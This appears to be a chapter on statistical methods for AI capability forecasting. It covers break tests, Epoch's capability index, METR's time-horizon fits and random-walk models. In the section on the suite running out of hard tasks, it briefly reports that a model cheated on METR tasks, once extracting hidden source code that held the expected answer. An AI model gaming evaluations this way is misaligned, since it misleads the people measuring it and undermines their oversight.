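The date of a break is often unknown. The sup-F test, also called the Quandt-Andrews test, computes the Chow F at every possible date except those too close to either end, and takes the largest value. Even when nothing has changed, this maximum tends to be larger than the F at one fixed date, so using the ordinary F table would produce too many false positives.

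The 5% threshold is about 8.7 instead of 3.84 when the series is long, one coefficient might change, and the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. An analyst who used 3.84 would find a break in roughly a third of the series that had none. The 8.7 threshold comes from theory for regressors without a trend, but release date is a trend. With a few dozen models or fewer, it is safer to simulate the distribution of the maximum test statistic.

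Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, a study of how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. A model proposes experiments on eight research tasks, and a fixed coding agent carries them out within 40 hours on one H100 chip. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the compute the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. The team tested 20 models and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when they came out.

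When the team fitted a single line to the logarithm of the multiplier, the residuals were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so they tested for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest F statistic was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. To judge its significance, they resampled the single line's residuals to make 3,000 artificial series without a break and ran the same search on each, rather than taking a critical value from a table. The p-value was below 0.001. The multiplier's doubling time was 14.0 months before the break and 3.0 months after it.

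The same scan on a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of the compute used to reach them, gave a largest F of 7.2, at the same date. The ordinary F table, which ignores the search over dates, would give a p-value of 0.008. The simulation, which accounts for the search, gave 0.12, so the result is inconclusive.

Searching for the break date also widens the confidence interval. The 95% interval for the compute multiplier's doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months if the date is re-estimated in each bootstrap resample, and 2.3 to 4.8 months if it is fixed at 11 December 2025. The estimated break fell on that date in only 48% of the resamples, and on the release of GPT-5.4 three months later in another 20%. The wider interval is better for forecasting because nobody had named the date beforehand.

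### Breaks that look like serial correlation

When a series has a break, fitting a single line to it leaves long runs of residuals with the same sign, just as fitting a line to curved data does, even if the errors around the true lines are independent. The record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), tabulated earlier, are an example. The next table gives the Chow F statistic for several possible breaks in that series, each at the release of the model that starts the later line.

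| Later line starts with | F, all 17 models (threshold 3.81) | F, without GPT-4 (threshold 3.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 30.5 | 1.6 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 58.7 | 10.2 |
| o1, December 2024 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

Either way, the largest F is at o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. Fitting separate lines before and after that date raises the Durbin-Watson statistic from 0.99 to 1.92 in the series without GPT-4, leaving little sign of serial correlation.

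Without GPT-4, however, F exceeds the ordinary threshold at every release from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. Two lines can approximate a smooth bend with the break placed at many different points, so the scan doesn't locate a break precisely. The maximum F of 10.2 would probably still be significant after allowing for the search, since in TasteVal's similarly small sample an F of 7.2 had a p-value of 0.12 and an F of 14.5 had a p-value of 0.003.

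Whether the *rate* changed is less clear. With GPT-4 included, the slope rises from 2.7 to 13.6 points a year at o1-mini, and the level jumps by 8.3 points. Without GPT-4, the level still jumps by 5.5 points, but the slope rises only from 10.3 to 13.6, a difference of 3.3 with a standard error of 4.4. Both fits support a jump in September 2024, but in this series the evidence that growth was faster after the jump than before it depends on including GPT-4.

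Serial correlation can also be mistaken for a break, because when errors persist, several lucky models in a row can look like a new trend. A standard bootstrap resamples residuals one by one, which removes this persistence from the artificial series and makes the p-value too small. In a long series, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors triples the variance of an estimated slope, so TasteVal's F of 26.5 could fall to as little as 9 after correcting for it.

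### How strong is the evidence for a faster ECI?

Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept the 17 models that set a record between then and December 2025. It fitted two line segments joined at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The fitted slope is 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%, although Epoch AI's summary describes it as 90%.

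Epoch AI used the BIC and the similar Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare this fit with a single line. A lower value is better for both criteria.

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Single line, 2 parameters | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments, 4 parameters | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The comparison counts the break date as one parameter. That is probably too lenient, because choosing the best of many dates usually improves the fit more than adding one ordinary coefficient would. Each extra parameter adds 2.8 to the BIC. The two segments would still win narrowly if the date counted as two parameters, with a BIC of 49.8, but would lose if it counted as three, with a BIC of 52.7.

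The AIC values also imply an F of about 10 for the change in slope. That is well above the threshold of 4.6 for a date chosen in advance but only slightly above the sup-F threshold of about 8.7, so the evidence is moderate. Epoch AI's own resampling gives a similar result, with the two segments scoring better than the single line in 90% of resamples on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

The size and timing of the estimated break are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare its fit with a smooth exponential curve, which would also describe faster progress, but without a break.

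Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later made that comparison. It fitted eight curves to early data and compared their errors in predicting later models up to six months ahead. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so these data support an acceleration more firmly than a break.

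### Did progress change, or the data?

A break can appear because different models or benchmarks entered the series, as happened with the two estimates of compute growth.

In the algorithmic-progress study, the most obvious possible explanation for an apparent change in rate is the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 that accounts for 103 of the models in the data. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to it was equivalent to using 7.2 times more compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A one-off gain could look like faster progress in a statistical model that allows only the rate to change. The data are also sparse before 2017, so the estimate of the earlier rate is based on few models. Leaving out the transformers could help test this explanation, but the remaining models gave a doubling time of 8.8 months with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8, which is too wide to be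 useful.

Epoch AI included models from before 2023 in the ECI if they had three benchmark scores, instead of the usual four. This probably didn't create the acceleration, because every record-setter had at least four scores and removing the older models barely changed the conclusions. The early slope is also too steep, because the first model in any list automatically sets a record, and the record then rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022 as better models entered. This would hide an acceleration rather than produce one.

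The shift to reasoning models is a better explanation. In a later edition, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Whether to call this a change in the data or in AI progress depends on the question. A forecast of the best available model should include the gain from a new type of model, but the forecaster also has to judge whether the new type can keep improving at the same pace.

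The dates do not fit perfectly. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, objects that METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several models without chain-of-thought reasoning lie on it. Epoch AI's ECI break, in April 2024, also comes before the first reasoning model. This may be partly because Epoch AI's two segments have to meet. They cannot represent a sudden jump, so the steeper segment has to start before the jump to reach the later scores. In the scan above, where the lines could be disconnected, the break moved to September 2024.

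The choice of benchmarks could also have changed what the index measures. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the accelerations in the ECI and in METR's time horizon may share a measurement artefact, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test on it has little power. The acceleration appeared both with the record-setting models and with only the main numbered releases from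 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the choice of models is a less likely cause than the choice of benchmarks.

TasteVal controls its benchmarks much better, because every model faces the same eight tasks. Two recent models refused one task, but comparing all models on the other seven left their multipliers almost unchanged. However, the multiplier depends on three reference points (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5), and each model's score comes from the reference point closest to it in time. By the stated rule, the reference point changes around December 2024 and June 2026, and neither date coincides with the break.

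The change in the mix of developers does not explain the break. OpenAI made five of the six models before the break, and Anthropic made six of the eleven from the break onwards. But refitting the published multipliers for OpenAI's models alone still gives a doubling time of about 14 months before December 2025 and 3.5 months since. Anthropic's models since then give 2.9 months.

The choice of measure might affect whether progress appears to have accelerated. Suppose a human expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 0.9 after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.5, and one that scores 1.0 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The compute multiplier doubles, although the final score is only 11% better. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.40 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose from 0.78 to 1.14. There is probably a real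 break in the compute that models need to match a score, but improvement in the quality of their final results has not clearly accelerated.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster growth into an existing forecasting model, with capability measured on the ECI instead of by date, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and assume that the new rate continues, although that rate is estimated from eleven models released over nine months.

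Breaks near the end of a series can depend on even less evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic estimated its own version of the ECI trend with breaks at several different models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, after the unusually strong Claude Mythos Preview joined the series. A comment on the same piece quotes a statement by Anthropic that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through eight earlier frontier models, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above it. Opus 4.7 set no record, so it did not enter the frontier trend and could not lower the estimated slope.

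## What is left over in the model behind METR's time horizons?

METR fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures, finds the model's time horizon from that curve, and then fits a line to the horizons. Both fits leave residuals, and a poorly fitting curve can distort the horizons used to fit the line.

### The two stages

METR gives each task a length t in skilled-human time. An AI model attempts each task about eight times and passes or fails each time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the probability of success as

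p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

For each AI model, the fit finds the h and β that make its record of passes and failures most probable. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

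The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h·(1/4)^(1/β). Its ratio to the 50% horizon depends only on β, so the two horizons must grow at the same rate whenever β has no trend over time. The almost equal doubling times that Kwa and colleagues found for them, 204 and 207 days, therefore add little independent support for the trend. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, later cautioned that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates.

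The second stage is an ordinary least-squares regression of log h on release date. Kwa and colleagues resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times to carry the first stage's uncertainty into the second. The resulting error bars for a single model are typically a factor of two in each direction.

These errors are highly correlated between models because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every horizon is too long. An error shared equally by all the models shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope or leaving a residual. This is why the scatter around the trend understates the error in any one horizon, and why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon.

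The slope does change if an error affects old and new AI models differently. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Calculated from these two models alone, the doubling time between March 2023 and August 2025 fell from 188 to 148 days, although neither AI model had changed.

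### Patterns across models and tasks

The logistic curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but they clearly are not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six independent runs of the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

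Different AI models also tend to do badly on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues took the difference between each model's success rate on a task and the rate predicted from the task's length, then divided it by the predicted rate. The average correlation between models was 0.38 for these residuals, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates. Task length therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

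In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec correlated these residuals between pairs of AI models, across tasks, and between pairs of tasks, across models. He found groups of models that do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and groups of tasks on which the same models do unexpectedly well or badly. These groups appear as blocks in the two tables of correlations.

His alternative starts by dividing a task into n steps, all of which the model has to do well enough. The probability of success is then the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

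P = π₁·π₂·…·πₙ = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)), where sᵢ = −log πᵢ

Ududec assumes that the sum in the exponent grows roughly as task length to the power α. He fits the logarithm of that sum with one term for the AI model, one for length and one for the task. Without the task term, the formula is the Weibull curve that engineers use for component lifetimes.

If every step carried the same risk of failure, α would be 1 and the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter, and a ratio of five would require an α of about 0.7. Either the risk per step falls as a task goes on, or the suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, which would produce a similar gap between the two horizons.

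The new model removed the blocks between AI models but not the blocks between tasks. The task term probably removed the blocks between AI models, since it can absorb difficulty that all AI models share. It can't represent a skill that only some of them have, such as cybersecurity, which might be why the blocks between tasks remain. Ududec is unsure whether the remaining blocks come from the choice of tasks or from something his model leaves out. Chance could also contribute, because a correlation estimated from a dozen AI models has a standard error of about 0.3.

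If the remaining blocks are real and extend across task families, the suite contains less independent information than its number of families suggests. METR's error bars treat families as independent, so they would be too narrow.

### Failures on very short tasks

Strong AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and these failures strongly affect the fit. A failure that the curve gives a probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure at even odds. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, with lower predicted success on short tasks. A shallower curve also tends to cross 50% later, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer task lengths.

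In a March 2026 review of its own method, METR recalculated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A strictly better record should not give a shorter horizon, so the drop is strong evidence that the logistic curve has the wrong shape for this model.

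A mistake in the fitting had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure included a regularisation penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, so it also made the trend too steep. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

METR then tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit, including curves with thicker tails, a ceiling of 99.5% on the success rate, and smoothers that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The differences were usually smaller for other models.

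METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time for each AI model, refitting the curve and predicting the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best, though most of the other logistic fits, the Weibull curve and one of the smoothers did similarly well. The best curve is simpler than the standard one, which has a separate slope for each AI model, even though the residuals show that the standard curve is already too simple. Estimating separate slopes apparently adds more noise than information.

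This comparison tests predictions for unfamiliar tasks within the suite's range of lengths. It provides little evidence about longer tasks or later AI models, which matter more for a forecast.

### Noise in the task lengths

The first stage uses task length as its regressor, but the lengths are far from exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where no human time is available, researchers estimate the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. This matters most for long tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

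Random errors of this kind flatten the success curve, much as errors in recorded compute flatten a regression line. The longest recorded task lengths are also more likely to be overestimates, so a model that passes those tasks appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

METR estimated the size of the effect using SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). It added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

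The table shows how several choices affect the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Each row changes only what it mentions.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
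| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. It lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because that model scored high on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

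All these estimates are probably compatible with METR's error bars. The gap between the first row and the last is 1.2 doublings, or less than five months of progress if horizons double every four months. For a distant forecast, an error of that size in the starting point matters less than an error in the growth rate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving the current horizon pushes back the forecast date of a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time pushes it back by 4.8 years.

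The corrections also affect the growth rate, because they are larger for the newest models. METR says noise in task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would therefore lower the end of the trend and leave the beginning almost unchanged. The author writing for METR also relays a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. The effect on the trend since 2019 would be small, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length.

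### Does the logistic curve create the straight line?

A critic on a forum went further and argued that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. As evidence, he kept β fixed and recovered a similar trend from each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks it had passed.

Replies to the post pointed out that other curves give the same trend. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a model passes every task up to its horizon and fails every longer one, then its overall accuracy determines the horizon without a logistic curve. There are 16.7 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so each extra 6% of tasks passed doubles the horizon. The trend is straight only if accuracy rises by the same amount each year. No choice of curve can guarantee that because, as one reply noted, it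 depends on when a model that solves one more task comes out.

METR's review supports the replies. The choice of curve changes Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 doublings, while horizons have doubled about 14 times since GPT-2.

The critic's experiment shows that a horizon contains little information beyond accuracy and the distribution of task lengths. The choice of tasks therefore matters, and the critic counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, the range in which frontier models' horizons rose during 2025. The fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes. The critic noted that the model passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity challenges, so a gap in one skill can look like a limit on task length.

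### The line through the horizons

In the second stage, Kwa and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.96 for 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. As with scaling laws, R² makes a fit look better than it is when the data cover a wide range. The models' log horizons have a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 doublings, so an R² of 0.96 still leaves a typical residual of 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6.

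The newest model, o3, was significantly above the line (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues thought that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had too few models to rule out noise. They called for a formal change-point test. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026, before it corrected the regularisation mistake, also suggest that growth sped up.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
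|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

If the growth rate were constant, the three windows would give similar doubling times. The doubling times get shorter on both suites, but the windows overlap, so these are not three independent signs of acceleration. The 2019 figure for the new suite also uses the three oldest horizons from the original suite. METR's 95% interval for the new suite since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196.5. That interval only covers uncertainty about tasks and runs, not the possibility that a different handful of AI models would have given a different slope.

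The two METR sources give horizons on the original suite for 13 models that set a record between March 2023 and November 2025, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. One record-setter, o1-preview, is missing. A straight line through these horizons gives a doubling time of 166 days, almost the same as METR's own figure. The Durbin-Watson statistic for the residuals is 1.36, just above the upper bound of 1.34, so it doesn't indicate serial correlation. But RESET rejects the straight line, with an F of 11.7 against a threshold of 5.0, and the best-fitting parabola bends upwards.

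Without the first GPT-4, the doubling time falls to 144 days and the F statistic to 1.4, which is no evidence of curvature. GPT-4 had the same kind of influence on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its horizon was also among the estimates that changed when METR revised the suite, so an F of 11.7 overstates the evidence for a bend since 2023.

Even if the recent pace is real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Residuals from past models can't show whether growth will slow.

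### Four trends that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces the two stages with a single Bayesian model that estimates uncertainty about tasks, AI models and the trend together. It borrows from educational testing, where statistical models estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its length, but a task can be harder or easier than average for its length. The ability of AI models follows one of four trends over time: linear, quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve with a ceiling.

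All four fit the new suite's data about equally well. Their scores on an estimate of leave-one-out predictive accuracy differ by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities are almost equally well calibrated. But their forecasts are very different. The table gives the forecasts, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Some forecasters associate reaching the 125-year horizon with an AI system that can automate coding.

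| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

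None of these intervals covers uncertainty about the shape of the trend. The extrapolation is also long. Even at 2,000 working hours a year, a 125-year horizon is more than 15 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5, while the new suite's data from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 cover about 6.5 doublings.

The near-equal scores are unsurprising if the score leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual for this kind of statistical model. The AI model's other results are still enough to estimate its ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out whole AI models, especially the latest ones, would be a harder test.

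A METR researcher replied that the more curved trends would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2, leaving the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law. The author then refitted all four trends to the longer series, and their scores differed by at most about three points. The longer series is hard to fit with a single smooth trend because it has a visible kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

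Another commenter, a data-science undergraduate, fitted two straight segments. The best break was in early 2024, and ability grew almost eight times as fast after it. When he combined the segments with the other trends to get the best predictions, the segments received 64% of the weight, which he described as "a lean, not a clear win". The result is informal, and nobody seems to have reviewed it. The early slope is also based on very few models. On the new suite, the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, which would make almost any early segment look flat. The break tests in the previous section have the same shortage of early data.

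The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length but only 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR researchers objected that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty because they fit it to all tasks of each length. The author conceded that he had misdescribed their method.

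A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about *twice* as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The first-stage residuals are the same in both analyses, but interpreting them differently changes the 80% horizon by more than a factor of ten. In the reanalysis, switching from a task of average difficulty to a randomly chosen one delays the forecast dates by 10 to 20 months. The choice between a linear and a quadratic trend has a larger effect on the date for the 125-year horizon, moving it by at least two and a half years.

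The author writing for METR describes a similar sensitivity in the AI Futures forecasting model, where one parameter controls how quickly growth in the time horizon accelerates. There is little data for estimating this parameter, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

More models would normally help distinguish between these trends, but the newest ones are the hardest to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Once a model passes almost every task, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends mostly on the formula assumed for the curve.

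In June, the problem was how to define a success. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. It once extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning.

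On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which includes an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

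With longer tasks, METR can measure horizons that were too long for the old suite. Longer tasks are also harder to time, so errors in task length could affect the trend more. If more of the new tasks require judgment, the mix of skills will also change with task length, and a bend in the trend could then come from the tasks instead of the AI models.

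## Is progress over time a line with noise or a random walk?

The trend lines fitted to the ECI and to METR's time horizons treat each model's deviation from the line as temporary. If a model scores five points above the line, the forecast for its successors hardly changes. That makes sense if the five points came from a lucky choice of benchmarks. But if they came from a better training method, later models will probably use it too, and every later forecast should be about five points higher. A random walk with drift treats every gain or setback as permanent.

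### Temporary errors and lasting shocks

A line with independent noise has the formula

y_t = a + μt + e_t

and a random walk with drift has the formula

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

where y_t is the score (or its logarithm) at step t, μ is the average growth per step, and the errors e_t and shocks n_t are independent with a mean of zero. Applying the second formula repeatedly gives y_t = y_0 + μt + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t. The line therefore contains only the current error, while the walk contains the sum of all shocks so far.

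Suppose a score that grows by 4 points a quarter on average is exactly on its trend, then rises by 9 in one quarter. If the trend is a line with noise, the score is now 5 points above the line and is expected to return to it, so the expected change next quarter is 4 − 5 = −1. If it is a random walk, the expected change is 4, as in any other quarter.

Every point affects the slope of a fitted line, but the usual estimate of a random walk's drift depends only on the first and last observations. That estimate is the average of the past m steps, which equals (y_t − y_{t−m})/m because the intermediate values cancel. The random walk's forecast starts from the last observation.

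### How quickly does the uncertainty grow?

The score τ steps from now will be y_t + μτ plus the τ shocks still to come. The forecast is y_t + μ̂τ, where μ̂ is the estimated drift. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

τ(μ − μ̂) + n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ}

If each shock has variance σ², the future shocks contribute τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m steps, so its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

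forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, so error in the drift is the larger part once the forecast horizon exceeds the number of past steps. In practice σ² is also unknown and must be estimated. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show that dividing the squared forecast error by an estimate of σ² instead of the true value raises its expected value by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 with five past steps and 1.15 with 16.

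The prediction interval around a fitted line widens much more slowly than a random walk's, because the line has no accumulating shocks. For 17 evenly spaced points, the line's interval widens by only 40% between one and 16 steps ahead, while the walk's grows to about 5.5 times its one-step width.

Epoch AI's published forecast for reasoning models comes from a fitted line, and its 90% interval widens by only 15%, from 8.8 points on 3 September 2026 to 10.1 points on 1 January 2027. A random walk fitted to the same period would have its interval widen by about 67% between those dates. If lasting shocks make up much of the variation in the ECI, a line's long-range intervals are far too narrow.

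### How unrelated series can seem related

Two unrelated random walks can also look related in a regression. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks with 50 steps each and regressed one on the other. The usual test should have been significant about 5% of the time, but it was significant in 76% of the simulations.

| Series in the regression | Significant at the 5% level | Average Durbin-Watson d | Average adjusted R² |
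|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk on one other | 76% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Random walk on five others | 96% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Changes in one walk on changes in another | 8% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

This is a spurious regression. A walk drifts away from its starting level and stays away for a long time, so over any one period two walks often move together or in opposite directions. The textbook formula treats the 50 points as independent. In a first set of simulations, the formula understated the standard error of the slope by a factor of 5.6, so a t-statistic had to reach about 11 instead of 2 to be significant.

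Giles (2015), in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*, points out that a larger sample makes the problem worse. He cites a proof by Phillips that the Durbin-Watson statistic in such regressions tends to zero as the series gets longer, so a value near zero is a useful warning sign in long series.

These walks had no drift, and with a single regressor R² was usually modest. R² is usually much higher when both walks drift upwards, which is the more relevant case for AI because capability scores, compute and spending have all grown. In Granger and Newbold's example from British data for 1947 to 1962, a regression of consumption on the money stock and one category of spending had an adjusted R² of 0.99 and a d of 0.59. When the regression used yearly changes instead of levels, the adjusted R² was −0.03 and d was 2.21.

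Their results led to a rule of thumb that a regression may be spurious if R² is higher than d. The ECI trend narrowly passes, with an R² of 0.94 and a d of 1.15 when GPT-4 is included, and 0.98 and 0.99 when it is excluded.

### Unit roots and cointegration

A unit-root test checks whether shocks are permanent. It models the deviation from the trend as u_t = ρ·u_{t−1} + new noise. If ρ is 0, the deviations are independent. If ρ is 0.5, half of a shock is left after one step and 3% after five. If ρ is 1, the shock never fades and the series is a random walk, which is said to have a unit root.

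The Dickey-Fuller test takes ρ = 1 as its null hypothesis. The analyst estimates ρ, subtracts 1 and divides by the standard error. Under the null hypothesis, this statistic does not follow the usual t-distribution, so the 5% threshold for a short series with a trend is about −3.6 instead of roughly −1.8.

A simple version of the test on the residuals of the 16 ECI record-setters after GPT-4 gives an estimated ρ of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.23. The test statistic of −2.1 does not reject a random walk (ρ = 1), although the Durbin-Watson test rejected independent errors (ρ = 0) in the same series. With this standard error, the estimate would have to be below about 0.16 to reject a random walk, so the test would usually fail to reject one even if the true ρ were 0.5.

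With GPT-4 included, the statistic is −4.6 and the test rejects the random walk, but this result depends on counting the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as a single step. Another test uses the changes between record-setters, scaled for the time between them. Neighbouring changes should have a correlation of about −0.5 if the errors are independent, since the score tends to fall back toward the trend after a lucky model, and about 0 in a random walk. The correlation is 0.11 with GPT-4, which favours the random walk, and −0.21 without it, which is compatible with either. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.26.

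Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them, such as the score minus β times log compute, keeps returning to a stable average. A regression of one on the other then describes a lasting relationship. An analyst can test for cointegration by applying a unit-root test to the residuals of that regression. The threshold has to be stricter than in an ordinary unit-root test because least squares picks the combination that varies least. With a dozen AI models, this test would be at least as weak as the one above.

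### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with the costs of older technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Their yearly series often had only 15 or 20 points. They considered most of these series much too short for unit-root tests, so they compared models by forecast accuracy.

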